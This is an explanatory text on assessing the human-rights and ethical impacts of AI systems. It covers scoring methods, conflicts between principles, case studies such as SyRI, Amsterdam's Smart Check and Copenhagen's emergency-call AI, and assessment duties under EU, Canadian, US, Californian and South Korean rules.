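Two systems can get the same score even if they distribute harm very differently. A department may give 90 points both to a system that slightly inconveniences everyone and to one that ruins a few people. Canadian departments do answer questions about how well a system works for people with different characteristics, but those answers count toward the same total as answers about security classification. The total can therefore fail to show how the worst-off people are affected, just as the average wait at the hospital clinic failed to show that some patients were overtaken.

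Grading each right separately prevents a low risk to privacy from cancelling a high risk to social assistance. But a single grade for social assistance still covers every claimant, with or without savings, and can understate harm to small groups in particular. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 claimants are in hospital and can't answer letters, so the office stops their payments for months. The harm to those 50 people is severe and almost certain, but exposure is low when measured against all claimants, which may lower the overall grade.

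The remedy is to grade that group separately. Its exposure is then rated very high, because the problem affects nearly everyone in it. UNESCO wants teams to specify, as far as possible, how risks differ between groups and which people are especially vulnerable, and the Catalan method counts vulnerability and dependence under gravity. Both depend on someone having thought of the hospital patients. They also mean more rows and work, which is one reason managers like totals, since a company with 200 systems can't easily rank them when each has ten grades.

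Such a company could rank its systems by the worst grade that any right receives. This would follow the Catalan rule that a good result in one area does not make up for a bad one in another. But both the ranking and the rule can miss harms that add up for one person. A claimant may have her payment stopped, have her data passed to the housing department and find that nobody can explain why. If each of these is a medium interference with a different right, the worst grade is medium, although she is surely worse off than someone who suffers only one. The designers have good legal reasons for treating rights individually, but a short description of what the most affected person would go through, placed next to the grades, would help a manager see the combined harm.

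### Would two teams give the same grades?

If ratings reflected the system rather than the people rating it, two competent teams would usually agree. There is little direct evidence on whether they do, but the people who rated harms in the *Farsight* experiment hardly agreed with one another. Researchers who sorted passages from assessment guides under headings agreed fairly well, so it seems much easier to agree on what a document is about than on how bad a future event would be.

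The *Farsight* raters judged short descriptions of harms, and a team that has studied one system for months with written definitions might do better. But written definitions still leave room for disagreement. One assessor can classify a lost month's income as an "economic loss", which means low remediability, while another classifies it as an "extra cost", which means medium. An assessor who has lived on benefits may well choose differently from one who hasn't.

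Inexperience probably makes the differences larger. FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights, interviewed providers, deployers and experts and found that many people who work with high-risk AI do not know how to assess or reduce risks to rights systematically.

The Catalan group addressed this through discussion among experts. It tried the method on four real projects, covering student drop-out, staff management, cancer treatment and a voice assistant for older people. In each case, specialists from the organisation (usually data protection officers) made a first analysis, discussed it with an expert in the method, took it to a group drawn from all the organisations in the project, and then revised it. AZOP reports that people with the right experience could finish a first round in two or three three-hour meetings. The designers say the method is not suitable for laypeople to carry out.

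Discussion very likely improves the grades, since colleagues catch one another's oversights, but agreement reached this way doesn't show that the method is reliable. To test that, researchers would have to ask several groups to rate the same system without communicating. The new software runs on the user's own computer without remote connections, which protects confidential projects but means the authority doesn't automatically receive ratings it could compare. The authority warns, in a statement quoted by Rijo, that the results depend on the information and assessments the organisation enters.

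A team can run a small version of the test at no cost by having two or three members grade each harm alone before discussing it, then compare their grades. Where the grades differ, the members have usually made different assumptions, for instance about whether landlords will wait for the rent. Discovering this before launch is better than settling on the grade in between. If they still disagree after talking, they could record both grades instead of hiding the disagreement.

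The second rating needs the same care. A Catalan team rates the remaining risk after choosing its mitigations, when it wants the number to go down. If the office promises to keep paying people during checks, the team can reasonably lower the gravity of a check. If the office promises to "train staff to use the ranking critically", a team that lowers the rating is only hoping the training will work. The method allows for later monitoring to correct such guesses, and a team could make them more honest by noting its evidence that each measure works.

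### What the score is for

Defenders of scoring can accept much of this criticism but reply that critics expect too much of a score. In Canada, the impact level determines which safeguards apply. At higher levels, for example, the rules on peer review and human involvement in decisions are stricter. Some duties apply at every level, as the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat points out, including testing, monitoring, a way for people to challenge decisions, and legal advice before development. The score therefore doesn't have to measure harm precisely, only well enough that most of the dangerous systems get the stricter review. A fixed formula also makes it harder for a department to go easy on a project it favours, because it would have to give false answers rather than just a generous opinion.

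This is a good reply to the complaint that points and grades are imprecise, but it works less well against errors that run in one direction. If unknown answers lower the score, the departments that understand their systems least will tend to get the lightest safeguards, even though they most need someone else to check their work. Random errors would at least send some systems to a stricter review than they needed.

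The reply also holds only if people use the score that way. Officials and journalists can easily read "moderate impact" as a finding that a system is fairly harmless, when it means only that the score fell between 26% and 50%. A high score does not rule a system out either, because the directive lists safeguards for Level IV systems, which implies that a department may run one. The benefits office's managers still have to decide separately whether to use the tool at all, and consider which groups it would affect as well as its level.

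## What happens when ethical principles conflict?

Avoiding harm can conflict with protecting privacy. Suppose the firm that makes the benefits office's ranking tool offers an upgrade that uses a year of bank transactions from all 10,000 claimants. With the upgrade, the office would find 400 errors in 1,000 checks instead of 300, and would needlessly delay 600 people instead of 700. But it would also have to collect the bank records of 9,000 people who made no mistake, and a bank statement can reveal that someone is ill, belongs to a union or has just left her husband.

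*The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019) calls this a tension, meaning a conflict in which achieving one value or goal appears to require giving up another. In a strict trade-off, nobody can get more of one value without losing some of the other. Many tensions in AI instead depend on current technology or institutions. The conflict over bank data may be one of these, since the office might find a way to catch the same errors while seeing far less of the data.

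Some conflicts between measures of fairness can't be resolved by adjusting the tool. Suppose that 400 of the 2,000 claims from people with irregular earnings contain errors, and 600 of the other 8,000. With the existing tool, 30% of checks find an error in each group, so the hit rates are equal. But among people whose claims are correct, the office delays 26% of those with irregular earnings (420 of 1,600) and only 4% of everyone else (280 of 7,400). It could narrow that gap by checking fewer people with irregular earnings, but then other gaps would open. As long as errors are more common in one group and the tool makes mistakes, no adjustment can give both groups the same hit rate, the same share of needless delays and the same share of missed errors, so the office has to choose which kind of equality matters most.

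Teams often settle such conflicts without noticing. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* cites an analysis which found that influential machine learning papers emphasised accuracy at the expense of almost everything else. A team with the same habits would buy the upgrade because it works better. With any of the next four methods, it would at least have to give a reason for its choice. The ethical matrix, described after them, helps a team see whom a conflict affects but does not settle it.

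### Weighing gains against losses

In a cost-benefit analysis, the office puts a value on every effect and adds up the results. It might estimate that each error found is worth €600 to the public and each needless delay does €150 of harm. The upgrade would then be worth €75,000 a year, or €7.50 for each person whose account the office searches. If the average claimant would accept the search for less than that, the gains exceed the losses.

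This gives critics a specific figure to dispute, but nobody knows the true price of the intrusion, and the office can't tell from the average how much a particular claimant would mind. Someone who buys little except groceries may not mind, while a woman who has fled a violent partner might not accept any sum to have her movements recorded in another database.

Analysts can also use the maximin rule, which picks the option that is best for the worst-off people instead of the one with the highest total. To apply it here, the team first has to decide whether the woman in hiding is worse off than a family that can't pay the rent because of a needless check.

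### Treating rights as limits

Someone who regards privacy as a right may refuse to do this sum. The workbook *AI Sustainability in Practice Part Two* (2024) describes this position as placing moral constraints on how people may pursue their goals. If claimants have a right not to have the state search their accounts without suspicion, neither €75,000 nor €75 million would justify violating it. The office could still ask a claimant for a statement if it had grounds to suspect an error. UNESCO takes this approach to social scoring and mass surveillance, which a team must rule out before it considers any benefits.

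People in Amsterdam disagreed about Smart Check, a tool for choosing which benefit applications to investigate. Paul de Koning, a consultant to the city, saw it as progress towards a fairer and more transparent welfare system. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate, saw a risk to claimants' rights that technical changes could not fix, according to an article republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city revised the model after tests revealed bias. This was a sensible response to people who wanted a better balance of gains and losses, but it did not address de Zwart's objection.

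The difficulty is deciding which limits are absolute. Human rights law allows no exceptions to the ban on torture, but it lets states restrict privacy for good reasons. Rights can also conflict. Claimants have a right to social security too, and the upgrade would spare 100 of them a needless interruption of their payments.

### The proportionality test

For rights that a state may restrict, courts examine the restriction in steps. The details vary between courts, but the benefits office could work through the test like this:

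1. **Interference.** The office establishes whether the measure affects a right, and how seriously. A year of transactions reveals a great deal about someone's private life, so the interference is serious.
2. **Legal basis.** It looks for a clear law that permits the measure. If the law only lets officials request documents from individual claimants, the office has to stop here.
3. **Legitimate aim.** Paying people the correct amount is clearly a legitimate aim.
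4. **Suitability.** The measure must help to achieve the aim. The upgrade does, because it finds 100 more errors.
5. **Necessity.** The office looks for a less intrusive measure that would do the job. It could rank claims without bank data, ask the top 2,000 claimants for three months of statements, and use those to choose its 1,000 checks. Suppose this finds 380 errors.
6. **Balance.** The office asks whether the remaining gain justifies the remaining intrusion.

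On a strict reading of the necessity step, the narrower search doesn't count as an alternative because it finds 20 fewer errors, so the full search reaches the last step. The case for it looks weak there, because the office would search another 8,000 people's accounts to find those 20 errors. That is 400 accounts per error, compared with 25 for each additional error the narrower search finds. A careful economist might reach the same conclusion, but only if the narrower search were among the options considered.

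SyRI was a Dutch government system that linked data from various agencies to predict who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the legislation behind it violated the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*, the court accepted that fraud detection met a "pressing social need", but found no "fair balance" between that aim and the intrusion on privacy. It also held that the government had a special responsibility to strike this balance because the technology was new and could have serious consequences. Leiden University's *Risk profiling act SyRI off the table* (2020) adds that the court criticised insufficient safeguards and a "serious lack of transparency".

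The test still requires judgement because its last step involves weighing benefits against harm. Its main advantage is that a team must look for a less harmful option before it can argue that the benefits are worth the harm.

### Reflective equilibrium

Reflective equilibrium, a term from the philosopher John Rawls, is the state people reach by adjusting their principles and their judgements about particular cases until they fit together. The benefits team would start with cases it feels sure about. Everyone might agree that caseworkers may check the payslips a claimant sends in, but may not read claimants' text messages to look for undeclared work, however many errors that would reveal.

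The team then looks for a principle that fits both judgements. "Use any data that improves accuracy" fails because it would allow the text messages. "Use only data about income" is better, but a bank statement shows much more than income. The team might settle on a narrower rule, that the office may use facts that determine what a claimant is owed and must avoid seeing the rest. This rule could lead the team to an option nobody had considered, in which banks send only monthly totals of money received.

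The adjustment can also go the other way. Suppose the existing tool counts how often a claimant has moved house, which predicts errors but has no bearing on what the claimant is owed. The team had been comfortable with this, but under its new rule it must either drop the data or explain why house moves differ from text messages and then amend the rule.

*What do we teach to engineering students* describes how people can defuse conflicts by making principles more specific until they fit together, but criticises the approach for seeming to assume that people can always overcome a conflict at least partly. No rewording of the principles would give the office all three kinds of equality between its two groups of claimants. A team that has never claimed benefits may also reach a comfortable agreement based on judgements that claimants would reject.

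### Mepham's ethical matrix

The table that Buçinca and colleagues use for finding harms is a variant of the ethical matrix, which Ben Mepham, a British bioethicist, devised in the 1990s to judge developments such as a hormone that makes cows produce more milk. In his version, each row is also an affected group (the cows had one too), but each column is a principle: well-being, autonomy or fairness. For the bank data, a small matrix in Mepham's style might look like this:

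| | Well-being | Autonomy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants with correct claims | 100 fewer needless delays, but more anxiety about being watched | Can't refuse without losing their income | Give up privacy because other people make mistakes |
| Claimants with errors | Smaller debts, if the office finds errors sooner | Less chance to correct a mistake themselves | People paid in cash are harder to catch |
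| Relatives who send claimants money | May stop helping, to avoid causing trouble | Never agreed to a search | Come under scrutiny only because a relative is poor |
| Taxpayers | 100 more errors corrected | Little direct say | More of the money goes to those entitled to it |

None of the calculations above included the relatives, although their names are in the statements. The team can read along a row to see that careful claimants gain in one respect and lose in another, and down a column to see which groups would lose so that another group could gain.

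The matrix has no weights, and Mepham intended it to aid discussion rather than to calculate the answer. Counting good and bad cells would be a mistake because splitting a row in two could change the result. The team should also ask the people concerned instead of guessing. In research described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in AI only slightly and did not change benefit recipients' basic rejection of its use in welfare decisions, so the team should not assume that entering "can appeal" under claimants' autonomy solves the problem.

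### What experts found in Copenhagen

*On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau et al., 2021) describes how a mixed team looked for conflicts between ethical principles in a real system. The team used Z-Inspection, a process for judging an AI system against the ethics guidelines of the European Commission's expert group. The system listens to calls to Copenhagen's emergency number and alerts the dispatcher if it suspects a cardiac arrest. Dispatchers had been missing about a quarter of cardiac arrests outside hospital, and each minute without resuscitation lowers a patient's chance of survival by roughly 10%.

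The software recognised cardiac arrests in a median of 44 seconds on recordings of 108,607 calls from 2014, compared with 54 seconds for dispatchers. It also missed fewer of them, but only 21% of its alarms were correct, compared with 33% of the dispatchers'. In a later randomised trial with 5,242 calls, dispatchers who received alerts did not recognise significantly more cardiac arrests than dispatchers without them. The emergency service had deployed the system in autumn 2020, before the trial results came out, so the experts were assessing a system already in use.

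About 30 people took part, including philosophers, lawyers, social scientists, AI engineers, cardiologists and patient representatives. The Copenhagen researchers who had commissioned the software joined them. The team excluded the firm that built the software, to avoid a conflict of interest, and never saw the details of the model. Four groups worked separately so no single view would influence everyone. They first described problems in their own words, then matched them to the headings of the European guidelines and merged the results in a workshop. Zicari and colleagues admit that without that structure they would have "discussed interminably".

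They ended up with ten ethical issues and nine tensions:

| Tension | What it meant in this case |
|---|---|
| Autonomy and accuracy | A system acting alone might be more or less accurate than one that advises a dispatcher |
| Privacy and accuracy | More data would probably improve the system but make privacy harder to protect |
| Autonomy and quality of service | Callers and patients might be research participants whose consent is needed |
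| Fairness and accuracy | The system may work well on average but discriminate against minorities |
| Safety and efficiency | False alarms can lead to wrong diagnoses and treatment |
| Accuracy and explainability | A model that people can understand may be less accurate |
| Security and accessibility | Protection against attacks may limit openness |
| Utility and economic interests | The system should improve care without disrupting work |
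| Safety and convenience | Clinical trials can show whether a device is safe but take time and money |

The team classed a tension as a "true dilemma" if any AI system for the same problem would face it, a "dilemma in practice" if it came from the features of this particular system, and a "false dilemma" if a known technical procedure would resolve it. The team found eight true dilemmas and one dilemma in practice, which concerned consent. This classification seems too pessimistic, because the experts traced the conflict between fairness and accuracy to biased training data, which is a feature of this system, and recommended, among other things, using more representative data.

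The experts did not settle the hardest question, which was whether dispatchers should be free to ignore an alert. They reasoned that because the software missed fewer cardiac arrests than dispatchers did, letting dispatchers overrule it could lead to deaths. But about four in five alerts were false, and sending ambulances to all of them could harm other patients.

Their five preliminary recommendations were more modest:

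- Help dispatchers understand the predictions, for example by showing which words triggered an alert.
- Make the training data more representative, or tell dispatchers when not to rely on the system.
- Involve potential patients and callers in redesigning it.
- Study how the dispatchers' questions affect its accuracy.
- Ask the authorities whether it needs certification as a medical device.

DataEthics' *How to use the EU's Trustworthy AI guidelines in practice* points out that the result is neither a certificate nor an approval. The team also had no power to make the emergency service follow its advice. *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025) rightly praises the method for exposing tensions that a tick-box exercise would hide, but someone still has to resolve them.

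Experts can do more if they start earlier. In *Co-design for Trustworthy AI*, Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues (2026) used Z-Inspection on a prototype from Seoul that explains a person's genetic risk of diabetes. They found a conflict much like the one over bank data, since richer genetic information might improve predictions but would expose more of a patient's most sensitive data. They wanted the designers to deal with this before clinical use because ways of collecting and sharing data tend to persist once in place.

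### Can a team justify any result?

A team's choice of method can decide the outcome. Weighing favours the full search if the benefits office prices the intrusion at €5 a head, but even the narrower search may be unacceptable if the office treats privacy as a limit. A manager who wants the upgrade could therefore write a respectable report in favour of it, and a colleague could write an equally respectable one against it using the same list of principles.

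*(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) repeats the old objection that principles may conflict and leave people unsure which takes precedence. Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, argue that nobody can find the right balance from the principles alone. They criticise US defence guidance for leaving such judgements to practitioners who may lack the expertise. It also matters who makes these judgements. Rudschies, Schneider and Simon (2021), in *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, found that public bodies, experts and private companies set different priorities among ethical principles.

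Ranking the principles in a fixed order works badly. Always putting privacy before accuracy would stop software from listening to emergency calls, even if this saved many lives, while always putting accuracy first would let the benefits office read text messages. Whittlestone and colleagues cite a House of Lords committee that declared it unacceptable to use AI that substantially affects someone's life unless the system can fully explain its decisions. That rule would forbid a very accurate diagnostic tool that could not explain its decisions, even if all its users thought the benefits were worth it.

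The objection also goes too far when it says that a team can justify *any* result. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* takes six conditions from medical ethics for overriding a principle:

1. The reasons for giving priority to the other principle are stronger.
2. Overriding it has a realistic chance of achieving its purpose.
3. No morally better alternative exists.
4. The infringement is as small as the purpose allows.
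5. The team minimises the negative effects.
6. It treats the people affected impartially.

The full search of bank accounts is hard to justify under the third and fourth conditions, because the narrower search achieves four-fifths of the gain with a fifth of the accounts. But two teams may reach different answers and still meet all six conditions, for example if one argues from total benefits and the other from the position of the worst-off.

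Defenders of unranked principles accept this and reply that an assessment should produce reasons that others can challenge. In the training exercises of *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), for example, learners don't search for one correct solution but identify the competing principles and justify their view. This reply works only if the written record contains something to challenge. "We balanced accuracy against privacy and consider the impact acceptable" does not. The benefits office would need to record:

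- **the conflict in concrete terms**, including who gains, who loses and how much
- **the options it rejected**, with the same figures for each, including the narrower search and a clearer claim form
- **the value judgement that decided the matter**, such as a price of €5 for the intrusion, and the reasons for it
- **the evidence and its gaps**, for instance that the figure of 400 errors comes from the firm selling the upgrade
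- **objections** from claimants and from members of the team who disagreed
- **who decided, when, and what would change their minds**

The date matters because reasons written after the office has signed the contract may be little more than excuses. A critic can also turn a recorded reason into a general rule and test it on other cases. For example, the full search would examine 100 accounts for each additional error found. If the managers think that is reasonable, they should accept a search of their own accounts on the same terms for mistakes in expense claims, or explain why their case is different.

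People outside the office also need access to the record, and someone needs the power to act on what they say. In the SyRI case, the government refused to disclose meaningful information about how the system inferred possible fraud. Human Rights Watch (2020) notes that this made it nearly impossible for people under suspicion to challenge the decision to investigate them.

Amsterdam was more open. Its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register disclosed that Smart Check used 15 data points and that the city had analysed the model for bias by characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality. *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (Rainforest Journalism Fund, 2025) reports that some biases remained in the live pilot, including one against women, and that the city scrapped the system. The pilot probably did more to end the project than any outside critic did, but the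 city's disclosures at least let anyone check its claims against the results. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (Lighthouse Reports) reports that Rotterdam, which also used an algorithm to detect welfare fraud, told journalists it had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

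## When does the law require an assessment?

A benefits office in the EU that uses AI to rank claimants almost certainly has to carry out a data protection impact assessment. From 2 December 2027, Article 27 of the EU AI Act will also require it to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). A Canadian federal department using the same tool would have to complete an algorithmic impact assessment and publish the results before launch. In South Korea, the firm that sells the tool would have to try to carry out an assessment, but would not be required to complete one.

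### Whom Article 27 binds

The AI Act classifies systems as high-risk by two routes. Some are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. Others serve purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, education, policing and decisions about public benefits. Article 27 applies only to Annex III systems, and only to these deployers:

- public bodies
- private organisations that provide public services
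- any organisation that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices for life or health insurance

Private organisations may provide public services in areas such as education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice, according to *Recital 96* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as the water supply, are exempt from the assessment whoever runs them.

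Under these limits, a public hospital that uses AI software to rank applicants for nursing jobs must assess the effects on their rights, while a supermarket chain that uses the same software to hire cashiers need not, although the system is high-risk in both cases. The supermarket still has other duties under the Act and under data protection law. The Spanish consumer federation CECU criticises Article 27's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025).

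A deployer has no duty under Article 27 if the provider concludes that its system poses no significant risk, because the system then does not count as high-risk even though it serves a listed purpose. The provider has to document its reasoning, and authorities can ask to see it. But a system that profiles people always counts as high-risk if its purpose is on the list, so the ranking tool's provider could not use this exemption.

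### What the assessment must contain

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, an unofficial copy of the article with the 2026 amendments, sets out six elements. The benefits office might fill them in like this:

| Required element | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| How the deployer will use the system in its own work | Caseworkers check the 1,000 highest-ranked claims and stop payments meanwhile |
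| For how long and how often | Every week for three years |
| Which people and groups it is likely to affect | Claimants with irregular earnings, their children, claimants in hospital |
| The specific risks of harm to them | A family misses the rent because of a needless three-week delay |
| How people will oversee the system, following the provider's instructions | Caseworkers may ignore the ranking |
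| What the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including governance and complaints | Emergency payment within two days; a named manager handles complaints |

The first row is valuable because it requires the office to write down its practice of stopping payments. But the office does not have to grade the harms, consult claimants or decide whether the benefits justify the risks. Nor does it have to explain why it needs AI at all, which UNESCO's questionnaire would require. The last row concerns what happens after the harm has occurred, so an office could describe a serious danger, add a complaints procedure and deploy the system.

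In Article 27's defence, other laws already cover much of this. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires public bodies to justify restrictions on rights when they apply EU law, and a completed FRIA does not make a disproportionate system lawful. But somebody may have to go to court to establish that the system is disproportionate, usually after it has done some damage.

The office must finish the assessment before it first uses the system. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider. This could save a small town a lot of work, but a provider's assessment may well leave out local practices. If the office considers that any of the six elements has changed, it must update the information. The office decides whether anything has changed, so an inattentive office may never update it.

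The office then notifies the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such systems, and sends it the completed questionnaire. Article 27 does not require the authority to approve the assessment, or the office to wait for an answer. It also does not require the office to publish the assessment. Under a separate duty, however, public authorities must enter a summary of the findings in an EU database when they register their use of a high-risk system. That database will be public except for the entries on policing and migration.

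### Can one assessment do for both?

Before the amendment, if a data protection assessment already met part of Article 27, the FRIA had to "complement" it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now lets the deployer refer to the relevant sections of the data protection assessment or copy them into the FRIA, though the two duties remain separate.

This is sensible where the questions are the same. If the benefits office has already examined how its use of earnings data could delay payments, it gains nothing by rewriting the answer. But it may overlook questions that the earlier assessment didn't cover. According to *Assessing the Assessments* (2023), a chart by the US privacy group EPIC, EU data protection law requires an account of the processing, its necessity and its effects on rights, but doesn't explicitly require testing for bias or evaluating whether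 a system affects some groups worse than others. Those last two questions would reveal the 30% rate of checks, so an office that copies a typical data protection assessment could easily miss it.

### When Article 27 takes effect

Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 8 July 2026, Parliament and the Council adopted the amending regulation, which postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III of the Act. The new date for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Article 27* lists the article under Section 3, so the delay covers it, and the Commission has since confirmed the new date.

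The legislators gave two main reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, and many countries had not set up the necessary authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the harmonised standards by October 2026. The late standards are a better reason for delaying the providers' technical duties than for delaying Article 27, because an office can find out which claimants will miss the rent without an engineering standard. It does, however, need information from the provider and an authority to notify.

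Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only provide more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which is almost the opposite of CECU's complaint. The amendment does little to address either complaint, since it leaves the six elements and the list of deployers unchanged.

If a provider sold a system before 2 December 2027, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. The preamble of the amending regulation extends this to later copies of the same type and model, so a bank that buys an unchanged 2027 credit-scoring product in 2029 apparently would not have to do a FRIA. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. If the benefits office starts using its tool in 2027, it could have nearly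 three years before it must comply with Article 27.

### The draft questionnaire

The amended article requires the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises the Act, to produce a questionnaire for deployers. *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published by the European Commission on 16 November 2026, introduces the draft. The AI Office wrote the draft with input from the EU's agency for fundamental rights, and its questions follow the order of the six elements. A draft explanatory notice covers who must do an assessment, when, and how the duty relates to the provider's obligations.

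Anyone can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027. The Commission also invited future deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to try the template on one of their own systems. If too many apply, it may select volunteers to cover a mix of uses, organisations and countries. The trial is a better test than comments alone, because people who fill in the template for a real system discover which questions they cannot answer.

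The Commission plans to offer the template as an online tool, and deployers will have to use it once it is final. Its wording therefore matters more than a voluntary guide's. Johnson and Heidari's students tended to notice the harms that their form mentioned. A compulsory form could influence thousands of assessments in the same way, so harms it omits may go unexamined across the EU.

### What happens to a deployer that ignores the duty

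Mantelero's point that the Act sets no specific fine for neglecting the FRIA still holds after the amendment. In *Chapter XII* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the list of offences punishable by up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover includes breaches of deployers' duties in Article 26, but not of the FRIA duty in Article 27. Legislators added another item to the list in 2026 but left Article 27 out, so member states still have to set the penalties themselves.

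The amendment creates one exception by letting the AI Office fine the companies it supervises directly for breaking any applicable provision, including those missing from the list. The exception covers deployers only if they, or a company in the same group, also provide the system. A general-purpose model developer that used its own system to run a private school might be covered, but an ordinary benefits office would not be.

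A deployer can also be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for giving an authority incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request. This would apply to a company that skipped its assessment and invented one when the regulator asked for it.

### Canada's directive

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is an internal government rule rather than an act of parliament. It binds about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (June 2025). It does not bind provinces, cities or companies.

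Within those institutions, the directive covers more systems than Article 27 does. It applies to any system that helps to make an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It applies even if an official makes the final decision, as long as the system produces a score or summary that the official sees along the way. It also covers systems that do not use AI, so it would probably still apply if the benefits office replaced its ranking tool with a simple rule that officials had devised from experience. It does not cover a system that only enforces a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18.

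The main exemptions are:

- institutions whose own laws exclude them, such as the Canada Revenue Agency
- the Canadian Armed Forces, although the defence department is covered
- national security systems, for which departments should still follow as many of the rules as they safely can
- systems from before April 2020 that departments have not significantly changed
- research and tests that affect no real clients

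A pilot counts as use if it influences decisions about even a few real people, so a department cannot avoid an assessment for years by calling its system a trial. A department can ask a central review board for an exception to a particular requirement, but it must explain why it cannot comply.

The senior official in charge of the programme is responsible for the assessment and for publishing it. After launch, the department reviews the assessment on a schedule and updates it when the system's functions or scope change. The guide's examples of significant changes include upgraded analytical capabilities and a new group of clients, but not security patches or routine maintenance.

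The safeguards depend on the impact level that the questionnaire assigns. As the directive stood in April 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat required no special approval at Levels I and II. A Level III system needed approval from the deputy head, usually the department's most senior official, and a Level IV system needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. Staff training requirements also increased with each level, from none at Level I to documentation at Level II, compulsory courses at Level III, and recurring courses with proof of completion at Level IV. Systems at the lower levels could make decisions without direct human involvement, but a human had to make the final decision at the higher levels.

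In the earlier example, one mitigation point moved a tool from Level III to Level II, so the department would also no longer need the deputy head's approval or the training courses.

Peer review requirements also rise with the impact level, from none at Level I to at least two experts at Level IV. The department can choose academics, government specialists, researchers from non-governmental organisations or a paid contractor, and must publish the review or a plain-language summary before launch. It can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The experts review the system itself, so they may find technical faults but miss that the department answered the questionnaire in its own favour.

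If a department does not comply, the Treasury Board can take any measure it considers appropriate under the Financial Administration Act. This gives the Board flexibility, but it also means the government enforces the rules on itself.

### The United States

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires federal agencies to assess "high-impact" AI before they use it. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Canada's threshold is lower, since the AI only has to contribute to the decision.

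The agency has to describe the system's purpose and expected benefits, the quality of the data, the costs, and the possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews it, and an official signs to accept the remaining risk. Agencies had a year to comply, and then had to stop using high-impact systems that did not meet the requirements. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing. Agencies list their AI uses in public inventories, but the memorandum does not require them to publish the assessments.

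State rules have been less stable. Colorado passed a law in May 2024 that would have required businesses to assess high-risk systems every year, and in August 2025 it postponed the start from February to June 2026. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he criticised Colorado's law by name in the order. The state's legislators were expected to rewrite the law in 2026, so the 2024 text is a poor guide to what businesses there must do now.

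California requires assessments through privacy law instead. Under regulations that took effect on 1 January 2026, larger businesses must assess uses of personal information that pose a significant risk to privacy, including automated decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and healthcare. They must complete the assessment before starting a new activity, and have until the end of 2027 for activities already under way. The stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing whose risks to privacy outweigh its benefits. Article 27 does not require this comparison. The California rules do not cover public agencies, such as benefits offices.

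The public rarely sees such assessments. EPIC found in 2023 that Virginia, Connecticut and several other states exempted data protection assessments from their freedom of information laws and let only the attorney general see them.

### The Council of Europe and South Korea

In November 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted an assessment method called HUDERIA. It is based partly on the 2021 proposal by Leslie and colleagues. A team analyses the context for risk factors, involves stakeholders, assesses the risks and impacts, and draws up a mitigation plan. HUDERIA gives affected people a role that Article 27 does not, but using HUDERIA is voluntary. Countries that ratify the Council's convention on AI must have some way of assessing and reducing risks, and they can choose a different method.

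South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies that offer products or services using high-impact AI must "endeavour" to assess the effects on people's basic rights beforehand. The act sets no fine for failing to do so, but it directs public bodies to give priority to products that have been assessed. Firms that hope to sell to the government therefore have a much stronger commercial reason to do an assessment than firms with only private customers.

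### The duties compared

The rows for the United States, California and South Korea describe the rules as authorities originally adopted them.

| Rule | Who must assess | When | Published? | Who reviews it | Penalty for not assessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Whoever decides how to use the personal data | Before high-risk processing | Not required | The data protection authority, if a high risk remains | Up to €10 million or 2% of turnover |
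| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, some lenders and insurers | Before first use, from 2 December 2027 | Summary in an EU database, for public authorities | The market surveillance authority receives it but need not approve it | Set by each member state |
| Canada's directive | About 97 federal institutions | Before production | Yes | Experts review the system above Level I | Internal government measures |
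| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Before high-impact use | Not required | Someone in the agency outside the development team | The agency must stop using the system |
| California's privacy rules | Larger businesses | Before a new activity; by the end of 2027 for existing ones | No | The state privacy agency can ask for it | Fines under state privacy law |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Companies offering high-impact AI | Before they offer it | Not required | No compulsory review | None |
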